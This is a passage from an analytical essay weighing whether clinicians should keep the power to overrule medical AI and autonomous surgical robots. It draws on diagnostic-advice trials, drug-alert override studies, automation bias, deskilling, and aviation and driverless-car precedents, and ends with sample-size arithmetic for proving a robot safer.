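The most useful recent trial for the override inequality comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answers of a program called CORA, along with the textbook and guideline passages it cited, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, about five points above the physicians' final accuracy.

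CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians gave the right answer in 31 of those, a catch rate of 34%. CORA was right in the other 644, and the physicians gave a wrong answer in 67 of those, a needless-intervention rate of 10%. Letting physicians overrule the program corrected 31 wrong answers but replaced 67 right ones with wrong ones. It would make patients safer only if the average catch prevented more than 2.2 times the harm caused by the average needless intervention. That is quite possible in dermatology, where missing a melanoma is far worse than taking an unnecessary biopsy.

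The table compares these physicians with the STITCHES surgeons and with the invented supervisor from the earlier worked example. Letting clinicians overrule the machine makes patients safer only if the machine's error rate is above the break-even rate.

| Supervisor | Errors caught (*s*) | Sound outputs rejected (*f*) | Break-even error rate if *G* = *L* | Break-even error rate if *G* = 10*L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
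| Worked example | 60% | 2% | 3.2% | 0.33% |
| Physicians in the trial by Chanda and colleagues | 34% | 10% | 24% | 3.0% |
| Surgeons in the STITCHES experiment | 39% | 23% | 37% | 5.5% |

The physicians did much worse than the hypothetical supervisor. If surgeons supervising a robot performed like these physicians, a robot with a 1% error rate would be safer without them, even if a missed error were ten times as bad as a needless stop.

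A second trial from 2026 had results more favourable to doctors. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 US clinicians on written cases in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then consulted a customised version of GPT-4, and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. The AI alone scored 87%, but its lead over the clinicians who used it could have been due to chance. Among clinicians who answered first, consulting the AI lowered their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases.

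Older results were worse. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. For a while, this was the standard example of doctors failing to benefit from a machine that outperformed them.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for the human-AI team. But a team can beat an unaided doctor and still do worse than the machine alone, as in the dermatology trial. Few of the studies measured patient outcomes. Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did not outperform AI alone. According to epocrates, they make an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

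### Rejecting sound advice

For decades, hospital prescribing software has warned doctors when a drug could be dangerous for the patient, and doctors can usually dismiss, or override, the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these warnings. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of the alerts. Reviewers judged anywhere from 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the hospital and the type of alert.

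*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that clinicians overrode 60% of the 24,849 drug interaction alerts generated over three years at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage, a sharp fall in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome (a dangerous drug reaction).

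If those overrides were typical, out of every 100 alerts clinicians accepted 40, rightly dismissed 41 and wrongly dismissed 19. Even if all 40 accepted alerts were sound, clinicians rejected 19 of 59 sound alerts, so *f* was at least 32%. This strongly supports premise 2. But clinicians were right more often than wrong when they overruled the software, because at least two in five alerts were not worth acting on, and no hospital would use a robot with that error rate.

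The alerts may partly cause the bad overrides. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, frequent false alarms lead clinicians to dismiss alerts out of habit and miss the warnings that matter. If so, *f* depends on how reliable the machine has been. Surgeons might interrupt a robot less often as they saw it make fewer mistakes, which would weaken the argument for removing surgeons from final control.

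Reputation may not be enough, though. Emanuel and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a program's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found this aversion, and that it was strongest among highly trained experts.

Doctors also make changes that aren't clear improvements. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), 20 experienced primary care doctors reviewed notes on simulated consultations based on 60 patient scenarios. Google's system g-AMIE wrote some of the notes, and clinicians wrote the others. On average, the reviewers thought 40% of the sections needed edits that were probably clinically relevant. Independent doctors who rated the notes before and after editing showed no clear preference for either version. Needless edits to a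 document do little damage, but the equivalent in surgery would be repeatedly stopping a robot to do something about equally good.

### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors from this bias. After a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half received sound advice throughout. For the others, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

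Physicians given sound ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice in some cases scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, they were right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, close to the 60% catch rate in the worked example. But physicians could ignore ChatGPT, and only about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, so some of the errors that seem to have been caught may never have been read.

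The trial did not include a group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than with no advice. A separate experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, reported in *AI Consilium* (2026), suggests that bad advice can do harm. Clinicians became less accurate when they received recommendations from a systematically biased AI, even when the AI showed a visual explanation of its reasoning.

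Automation bias lowers *s*, which makes the supervisor a weaker safeguard, but it doesn't change *p*. A robot that makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions still makes 100 errors when its supervisor stops paying attention, and if the hospital removes the supervisor, all 100 reach patients.

Defenders of override can also point out that a supervisor who trusts the robot too much will interrupt fewer of its sound actions too, so *f* should fall along with *s*. Suppose automation bias halves both rates in the worked example, where the robot's error rate is 1% and *G* = 10*L*. The supervisor then catches 30 errors instead of 60 and makes 99 needless interventions instead of 198. The net benefit of override falls from 402 units to 201 but remains positive. A supervisor who never intervenes provides no benefit and does no harm, but the hospital still pays for protection it doesn't have.

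The dermatology trial gives some evidence that the rates of good and bad rejections move together. When CORA was right and the physician's first answer was wrong, physicians rejected CORA's answer 66% of the time if they saw no support for it in the cited passages, and 23% of the time if they did. When CORA was wrong and the physician's first answer was right, physicians kept their own answer 92% of the time if they saw no support for CORA's, and 35% of the time if they did. Both kinds of rejection were therefore a little over a third as common when physicians saw support. These figures come from small groups (only 48 decisions in the second case), and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting passages at random.

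So automation bias alone is a weaker argument for removing the surgeon than it first appears. Premise 3 holds only if the supervisor both misses the robot's serious errors and interrupts it when it does something odd but harmless.

### Losing the skill to intervene

A surgeon who supervises a robot and no longer operates may lose skill and find it harder to recognise a mistake or an unusual but sound technique. The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI that highlights these growths came into use.

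That is a relative fall of about a fifth. If a surgeon's catch rate fell by the same proportion, from 60% to 47%, then at a robot error rate of 1% and *G* = 10*L* the net benefit of override would drop from 402 units to about 272, assuming needless interventions stayed the same. Skill loss would also lower *G*, since the surgeon may have to finish the operation by hand. Like automation bias, skill loss makes a rescue less likely but doesn't make the robot safer.

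The colonoscopy finding may not hold up. It came from comparing examinations before and after the AI arrived, and something else may also have changed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a similar AI. Experienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant lasting change in either group.

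This doesn't rule out skill loss either. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the results are uncertain enough to be consistent with a moderate loss or a moderate gain. More importantly for robots, all these doctors still steered the instrument and inspected the bowel themselves while the AI pointed out suspicious spots. A surgeon who supervises a robot that does all the cutting gets no such practice, so the colonoscopy results probably understate the risk to surgeons' skills.

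### Evidence from robots

There is very little direct evidence about surgeons supervising autonomous robots. Nobody seems to have planted faults in an autonomous surgical robot during an operation and measured how many the surgeon noticed and how long the surgeon took to regain control. Without such an experiment, any values for *s* and *f* for a medical robot are guesses.

A handover of control can begin with the robot, which must detect that something has gone wrong, alert the surgeon and give up control safely. It can also begin with the surgeon, and the robot must then give up control with as little delay as possible. Time is the most important factor in both cases, according to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, yet researchers who automate parts of an operation rarely assess handovers. They seldom test the interface between surgeon and robot either,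 although such tests are more common in research on self-driving cars.

A few experiments come close to testing this. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes live trials of a robot that moves the camera while a surgeon operates. A urologist with 27 years of experience finished in 16.2 minutes without correcting the camera by hand. A surgeon with five years of experience needed 35.4 minutes and intervened four times. With one operation each, the trials are only weak evidence that less experienced surgeons intervene more. The second surgeon was also responding to real difficulties with the view, so the trials don't show how often surgeons intervene unnecessarily. Aiming a camera badly is also less dangerous than misplacing a blade.

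*A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* tested a robot that removes blood from the operating field. The robot estimated the surgeon's mental workload from brain activity and eye movements, and started suction when the workload was high. Surgeons finished faster and found the task less demanding, but the experiment did not test whether they could catch the robot's faults. The design also complicates supervision, because the robot acts by itself when the surgeon has the least attention to spare for watching it.

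In the STAR operations on pigs, the operator adjusted a third of the stitches by hand, which shows that a human can usefully correct a surgical robot. But STAR paused between stitches, and a robot that dissects continuously would give its supervisor fewer chances to intervene. *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review of robotic surgery, warns that success at supervised steps does not show that a robot can manage a whole operation. It calls for every automated function to have a stated handover plan and override rights, which is sensible, but stating a plan does not show that the handover would work.

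### From a screen to a moving instrument

The clearest difference between the advice trials and an operating theatre is how much time clinicians have to respond. Clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent ten to twelve minutes on each case. The gallbladder robot SRT-H produces its movements in bursts of about two seconds. A surgeon who needs three seconds to notice a bad movement, decide to stop it and reach the button will stop the robot after the movement has finished.

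In the earlier breakdown of the catch rate, the surgeon reacted in time to 83% of the errors they noticed. If a surgeon noticed the same share of errors but reacted in time to only 30% of them, the catch rate would fall from about 60% to 22%. Clinicians reading advice rarely run out of time to react, so their catch rates could overestimate how many of a fast robot's errors a surgeon would catch. They may be about right for a slow robot that pauses, like STAR.

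Physical actions are also harder to reverse than advice, though timing matters even for advice on a screen. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, built a program that checks clinicians' decisions and warns them about serious problems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda first tried running the check when a patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back. A surgeon who overrules a robot when a clip is half closed on an artery has a much harder problem, because opening the clip, closing it fully or leaving it may each injure the patient. This makes *L* larger and *G* smaller than they are for advice.

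One difference in the surgeon's favor is that some surgical errors are easier to see than a language model's errors, which would raise *s*. A surgeon can see a needle heading for the wrong tissue, while a wrong diagnosis on a screen looks much like a right one. But if the robot and the surgeon had both misread the anatomy, the surgeon would not see that the robot was cutting the wrong duct, because its movements would look competent.

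Advice programs and autonomous robots also differ in what happens when the human does nothing. A doctor who ignores a program's advice carries on with their own plan, but a robot keeps operating unless the surgeon stops it. Stopping it requires a deliberate act with immediate consequences, whereas rejecting advice takes no effort for someone who has already made up their mind. Surgeons would therefore probably interrupt a robot far less often than doctors and surgeons rejected sound advice (10% and 23% of the time, respectively), and they might also let more errors pass. The advice studies make both premises plausible for robots, but the break-even rates in the table shouldn't be read as forecasts for an operating theatre.

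### Better interfaces and training

Defenders of human override can reply that the supervisors had bad tools and little practice. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, points out that many participants in the trials where AI alone beat doctors with AI had never used an advanced system of this kind. Their results are a poor guide to how trained clinicians would perform with one.

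The comparison between the GPT-4 trials supports this reply. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial, in which doctors gained almost nothing from the model, but changed how doctor and AI worked together. Each analysed the case, then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed, criticised both analyses and invited discussion. This time doctors gained 7 to 10 percentage points, although the AI alone scored about the same as in the earlier trial. No one randomised doctors between the two designs, so part of the gain may have come from the two years between the trials, since many of the later participants used generative AI every week.

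The AI's analysis in this study was supposed to be independent, but when the doctor answered first, it contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI seems to have been influenced by what the doctor wrote. A surgeon and a robot that influence each other this way could agree on the same mistake, and then neither would be much of a check on the other.

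*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised test of a redesign. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, and a traffic light that rated its advice for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

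Hospitals have improved real systems too. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and brought back a more selective one with 75% fewer alerts, which doctors accepted more readily. At first, clinicians in Nairobi who could see Penda's warnings left almost as many serious problems unresolved as colleagues who could not. Penda then cut the response time to under three seconds, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their peers. After these changes, the clinicians who saw warnings resolved substantially more problems. OpenAI, whose model produced the warnings, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

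Explanations meant to help a supervisor judge a machine are a less reliable remedy. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from them in 2024. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But the physicians in the dermatology trial gave up correct answers when a cited passage seemed to support a wrong one. Digital Health Insights (2026) also reports an August 2026 study of skin images, which found that explanations can do more harm than good. Clinicians might be less likely to stop a robot from cutting the wrong duct if it displayed a convincing reason for the cut than if it displayed no reason.

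These experiments show that poor supervision is partly a design problem, so with better design clinicians could catch more of the machine's errors than they have in studies so far. The experiments don't yet show that good design makes a human veto worthwhile when the machine performs better than the clinician. In the redesigned GPT-4 trial, doctors scored close to the AI but not above it. Vaccaro and colleagues found smaller performance losses when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In surgery, that would mean dividing the operation between surgeon and robot instead of having one watch the other.

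Another difficulty is that the traffic light's colour came from three other language models that rated ChatGPT's advice, so machines did part of the error-spotting. If such ratings were good enough to guide a surgeon, an engineer could use them to pause the robot automatically whenever the light turned red. The surgeon would then contribute by catching errors while the light was green.

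## Machines that already act without waiting for a person

Doctors in the advice trials had minutes to think before they overruled the software. Other machines already treat patients when nobody has time to overrule them. An implantable defibrillator, placed under the skin of the chest, monitors the heart's electrical signals through a wire. When it detects a rhythm that could kill, it delivers a shock within seconds, without human approval. The patient may be about to pass out, and their cardiologist is probably miles away, so a human supervisor would catch almost none of its errors.

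### Defibrillators and insulin pumps

People control the defibrillator in other ways. A cardiologist chooses the heart rate at which it responds and can reprogram it or turn off the shocks. On most models, holding a magnet over the device suspends the shocks until someone takes the magnet away, which helps when a faulty device keeps firing.

Needless shocks are common. In MADIT II, a trial in people with hearts weakened by a heart attack, 83 of the 719 patients with a defibrillator (11.5%) received at least one. Of all the episodes in which the devices fired, 31% were inappropriate, usually because the device misclassified a fast but survivable rhythm as lethal. Even so, 14.2% of the patients with defibrillators died over an average of 20 months, compared with 19.8% of those without. A needless shock is painful and frightening but seldom fatal, while an untreated cardiac arrest nearly always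 kills the patient.

In a later trial, MADIT-RIT, researchers set some implanted defibrillators to ignore any rhythm slower than 200 beats a minute. Over about 17 months, 4% of patients with this setting received needless treatment (a shock or a burst of rapid pacing), compared with 20% of patients with conventional settings. Deaths were also lower, at 3.2% compared with 6.6%. People made the devices safer by studying earlier mistakes and changing the rule, without intervening in any individual shock.

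Defibrillators in gyms and railway stations come in two kinds. Most analyse the patient's heart rhythm and then tell the rescuer to press a button to deliver the shock. Fully automatic models give a warning and deliver the shock themselves, which removes the risk that a frightened bystander won't press the button. However, a rescuer with a button can wait if somebody is touching the patient, which the machine can't detect. With either kind, the rescuer decides whether to attach the pads and can pull them off. Under American Heart Association guidance from 1997, the software should withhold a shock for more than 99% of normal rhythms. Engineers can check this against a library of recordings because the trigger is a single electrical signal.

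In an automated insulin system, a sensor measures glucose every few minutes and an algorithm adjusts the flow from a pump, including while the wearer sleeps. A six-month randomised trial published in 2019 tested one such system in 168 people with type 1 diabetes. Users' time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group's stayed at 59%. Users still told the pump how much carbohydrate they were about to eat, and they could add a dose or pause the insulin.

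A system called the bionic pancreas leaves its user less to do. The user enters their body weight once, then labels each meal as usual size, larger or smaller. The algorithm chooses every insulin dose. The user can't change a dose but can disconnect the pump, which is safe for a short time. In a 13-week trial published in 2022, average HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and did not change with standard care. Severe low blood sugar was more frequent with the device, though the difference could be due to chance.

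*Automating medicine the ethical way* (Whitby, 2015), a chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's *Machine Medical Ethics* (2015), describes the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software gave massive overdoses to at least six patients over two years. Earlier models had hardware that physically blocked a dangerous beam. The Therac-25 relied on software instead, so a software error could both cause an overdose and disable the safeguard against it.

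### The collision over Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision warning system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a cargo Boeing with two pilots were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reported in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that one controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while the main telephone lines and part of the radar system were out of service. The controller noticed the danger late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after that instruction began, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

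A spare pilot in the Tupolev's cockpit pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, told the crew again to descend and said the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The Boeing's crew followed its own TCAS instruction and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

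The BFU concluded that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. They had never practised with TCAS in a simulator, because their simulators lacked it. They could not have avoided the collision by sight, because the aircraft were closing at more than 360 metres per second in the dark.

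The investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, was already reviewing its rules after two airliners nearly collided over Japan in January 2001. In that case too, a controller had contradicted TCAS and a crew had gone against its advice, according to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003). Under the revised procedure, pilots must follow the system even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre opposite to its advice. ICAO also warns that an aircraft the pilots can see may not be the one that set off the alarm.

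TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on aircraft, is the best precedent for ranking a machine above a human, but it outranks the air traffic controller, not the pilot. Pilots must follow TCAS "unless doing so would jeopardize the safety of the aeroplane", and the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* leaves the captain responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. The European regulator, EASA (2013), calls the crew's prompt response the most important single factor in how well the system performs. The surgical equivalent would be a machine that instructs a surgeon who still holds the instruments.

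The case also shows the danger of overriding only part of a coordinated system, which has little to do with who has better judgement. Descending was a reasonable way to avoid the Boeing, provided the Boeing did not descend as well. TCAS had given the two crews coordinated instructions, and the controller's intervention replaced only one of them. A surgeon could create a similar conflict by taking control of one of a robot's instruments while the robot kept moving the other. Stopping both arms or leaving both alone might be safe, but overriding only one could tear the tissue between them.

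### Software that takes the controls

The US Air Force goes further than the airlines and lets software fly the aircraft. Since 2014, F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system waits until almost the last moment when the aircraft can still recover, then rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and hands control back. It protects pilots who have passed out in a tight turn or become fixated on a target. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had passed out over Arizona, and the Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

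A conscious pilot can override the system or turn it off. Its designers aimed first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. That order makes sense for a safety device because pilots would probably disable a system that kept interrupting them at low altitude.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that moved the controls for a few seconds at a time to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

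On 29 October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. According to Indonesia's transport safety committee, the pilots brought the nose back up more than 20 times. Each time, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switch. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The day before, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft, cut power to the motor MCAS was driving, and landed safely.

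Ethiopian investigators described a different failure of human control in the second crash, in March 2019. That crew also cut power to the motor, but at high speed they could not turn the manual wheel that should have replaced it. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. American investigators objected that the Ethiopian report contained too little about how the crew had handled the aircraft, including its speed. The pilots could switch off the motor in both crashes, but the Lion Air crew did not know they needed to, and doing so was not enough to save the Ethiopian flight.

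Boeing redesigned MCAS to address the technical part of the problem. The version that US regulators approved in 2020 compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column.

### Driverless cars

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and their record is the largest body of evidence on removing a human operator. The company compiles this record from the crash reports that US regulators require. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, which works out to about 3 instead of 58.

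The figures for human drivers come from police records, which Waymo adjusts to match the areas where its cars drive. It also assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers. Without that assumption, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

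Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and its excellent average concealed a weakness in one unusual situation there. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone near San Francisco. Another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing the traffic. Six days after the construction-zone incident, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", although nobody was hurt. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, adds that California had imposed an earlier restriction in May after similar incidents, and that Waymo's corrections had not solved the problem.

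People still have some control over these cars, even with no one in the driver's seat. Remote staff help when a car meets a situation it can't handle. Waymo says they respond to the car's requests for help and suggest routes but don't drive it. A passenger can ask the car to pull over, and a state can withdraw the whole fleet from a type of road, as California did. After that ban, Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

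The crash statistics support premise 1, but they don't compare a Waymo driving alone with a Waymo whose supervisor can brake. A car in trouble can also usually pull over to safety, while a surgical robot often has no equivalent safe state.

### When a machine can safely have authority

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate scales and sees deadly risks at the far end of each. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers believed that MCAS, an automated flight control system, could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and pilots were not trained to override it.

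Too much human control also causes deaths, because it leaves people free to make fatal mistakes. Shneiderman's remedies include train controls that stop drivers from speeding round bends, and a lock that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust unless a gauge shows the aircraft is on the ground. Pumps for pain medication have similar safeguards. A patient can press a button for more medication, but to prevent an overdose, the pump won't give another dose for the next 6 to 10 minutes and limits the total over several hours. Neither the patient nor the pump has complete control.

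Shneiderman accepts almost complete machine control for a few devices, including airbags, pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, because people have no time to intervene. But such devices need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. Shneiderman wants a high degree of both automation and human control for complex and poorly understood tasks.

The cases suggest five conditions under which a machine can safely act on its own, and each corresponds to part of the override inequality. If there is no time for human judgement, the catch rate *s* is close to zero and a supervisor adds almost nothing. A narrow task, a well-tested trigger and independent sensors keep the error rate *p* low, or at least let engineers measure it. A known safe action limits the damage when the machine is wrong. The ratings below are judgements, and several are debatable.

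| Machine | Narrow task | No time for human judgement | Well-tested trigger | Independent sensors | Known safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implantable defibrillator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Automated insulin pump | Yes | No, but the user may be asleep | Yes | No | Yes, for a short time |
| TCAS | Yes | Very little | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
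| MCAS before its redesign | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Gallbladder robot | Partly | Rarely | No | Not yet | At some steps |

A narrow task is not enough to make an autonomous machine safe, since MCAS had one of the narrowest. Independent sensors are not always necessary. A defibrillator with a broken wire can shock a healthy heart, but doctors accept that risk because the patient usually survives. Wrongly pushing an airliner's nose down is much more likely to be fatal, so MCAS needed a second sensor far more than a defibrillator does.

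Almost all the successful machines also let someone stop them, even if only with a magnet, so they are precedents for autonomy but not for removing human override. The closest precedent for removing it is modern Airbus aircraft, whose computers can ignore a pilot's command that would endanger the aircraft. Whitby reports that this improved safety less than expected. Automation made some crews complacent, created new kinds of error and concentrated the work at the worst moments.

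In Whitby's account, aviation became safer because the industry changed training and procedures along with the machines, and involved pilots at every stage. Airline pilots in the late 1940s were mostly ex-military and resisted automation. They accepted autopilots because the devices spared them hours of tedious work, and probably also because pilots could switch them off. Later changes reduced pilots' freedom, but the industry could usually show that they saved lives. Whitby wants hospitals to release experienced doctors from some of their normal duties to help design medical machines, plan the training and investigate accidents. Clinicians would also practise taking over from a faulty device, as pilots do with autopilots.

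Whitby can't separate the effect of consulting pilots from that of better radar and navigation, so the history at best suggests that consulting them helped. The two aviation disasters fit that idea, though. The Tupolev's crew had contradictory instructions about which authority to obey, and the Lion Air crew were fighting software that their manual did not describe.

### Would gallbladder surgery qualify?

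The SRT-H robot placed clips and cut between them, which is a fairly narrow part of the operation. Someone must first free the duct and the artery from the surrounding tissue, which may be inflamed or scarred, and the arrangement of the ducts varies from patient to patient.

Surgery differs most from the successful cases in how much time it allows. A cardiac arrest needs immediate treatment, but a surgeon can usually look at a duct for another minute before clipping it without harming the patient. If a robot moves too fast for anyone to intervene, engineers designed it that way, and they could make it pause before each clip. Sudden bleeding is the exception because seconds may matter, but finding and sealing a bleeding vessel in a pool of blood is much less predictable than placing a clip.

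The trigger is also harder to test. A defibrillator responds to a heart rhythm, whereas the gallbladder robot has to recognise the right duct in a camera image, and eight successful runs on pig organs are far less evidence than defibrillators have behind them. Surgeons can inject a dye that shows the bile ducts on an X-ray or makes them glow under infrared light, and a robot could in principle be programmed to cut only if this image agreed with its own identification. That would protect against one misleading view better than a second camera pointed at the same tissue.

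Whether the robot has a safe option depends on the step. Before the first clip, it can hold still. Once it has cut into an artery, holding still lets the patient bleed, and closing a clip blindly could damage the main bile duct. So the strongest candidate for machine authority in this operation is refusing to cut when the two images don't match. The surgeon would have time to look again, and a mistaken refusal would keep the patient under anaesthetic for a few more minutes.

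## How a robot could be shown to be safer

A hospital could test Premise 1, that the robot makes fewer errors than the clinician, by counting the harms each causes. The result would depend on which clinician the robot is compared with, and the worst surgical errors are so rare that a fair count can require tens of thousands of patients.

### Safer than whom?

A developer could compare a robot with the average surgeon, the best surgeon available, no surgeon at all, or a surgeon supervising the same robot. A health service deciding what to buy might reasonably compare it with the average surgeon, while a patient whose local surgeon is excellent would want it compared with that surgeon. In a place without surgeons, the robot only has to do better than no treatment. Under the override inequality, though, only the comparison with the same robot under supervision bears on whether to remove the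 override.

Figures for driving software show how easily these baselines get mixed up. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), cars using Tesla's supervised driving software travel about 5.1 million miles per major collision, compared with 0.7 million for a US benchmark. The benchmark includes many older cars with no safety technology, and the Tesla cars had a human driver ready to take over, so the figures can't show how well the software drives alone or how much the driver helped.

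A direct test of the override would randomly assign patients to a robot that a surgeon can override or to the same robot without an override. Suppose the robot alone seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000, and a surgeon would prevent 60% of those harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 30,500 patients in each group. It would also have to count patients harmed by needless interventions.

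In *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft paper for a US surgeons' society, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues recommend randomised trials for any technology that can start an irreversible action by itself. They don't propose including a group in which surgeons can't override the robot. Few ethics committees would approve one, because a surgeon might see the robot about to make a mistake and be unable to stop it. Researchers could first run a trial without override on animals or in simulators, with faults planted in the robot.

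### Counting harms that seldom happen

If a robot's true failure rate is π, the chance that it completes *n* independent operations without a failure is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for π gives the highest failure rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived this formula for small trials of new treatments. For the gallbladder robot SRT-H, which succeeded in all eight of its attempts, it gives an upper limit of 31% on the failure rate. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients were unharmed.

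For larger numbers the formula is close to 3/*n*, which drug-safety researchers call the rule of three, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. For example, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study that planned to include 1,250 patients. If none of them developed liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

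The table shows roughly how many operations a robot would need to perform before its developer could claim, with 95% confidence, that its rate of serious harm was below a given level.

| Rate of serious harm to rule out | Operations needed if no patient is harmed | If one is harmed | If two are harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

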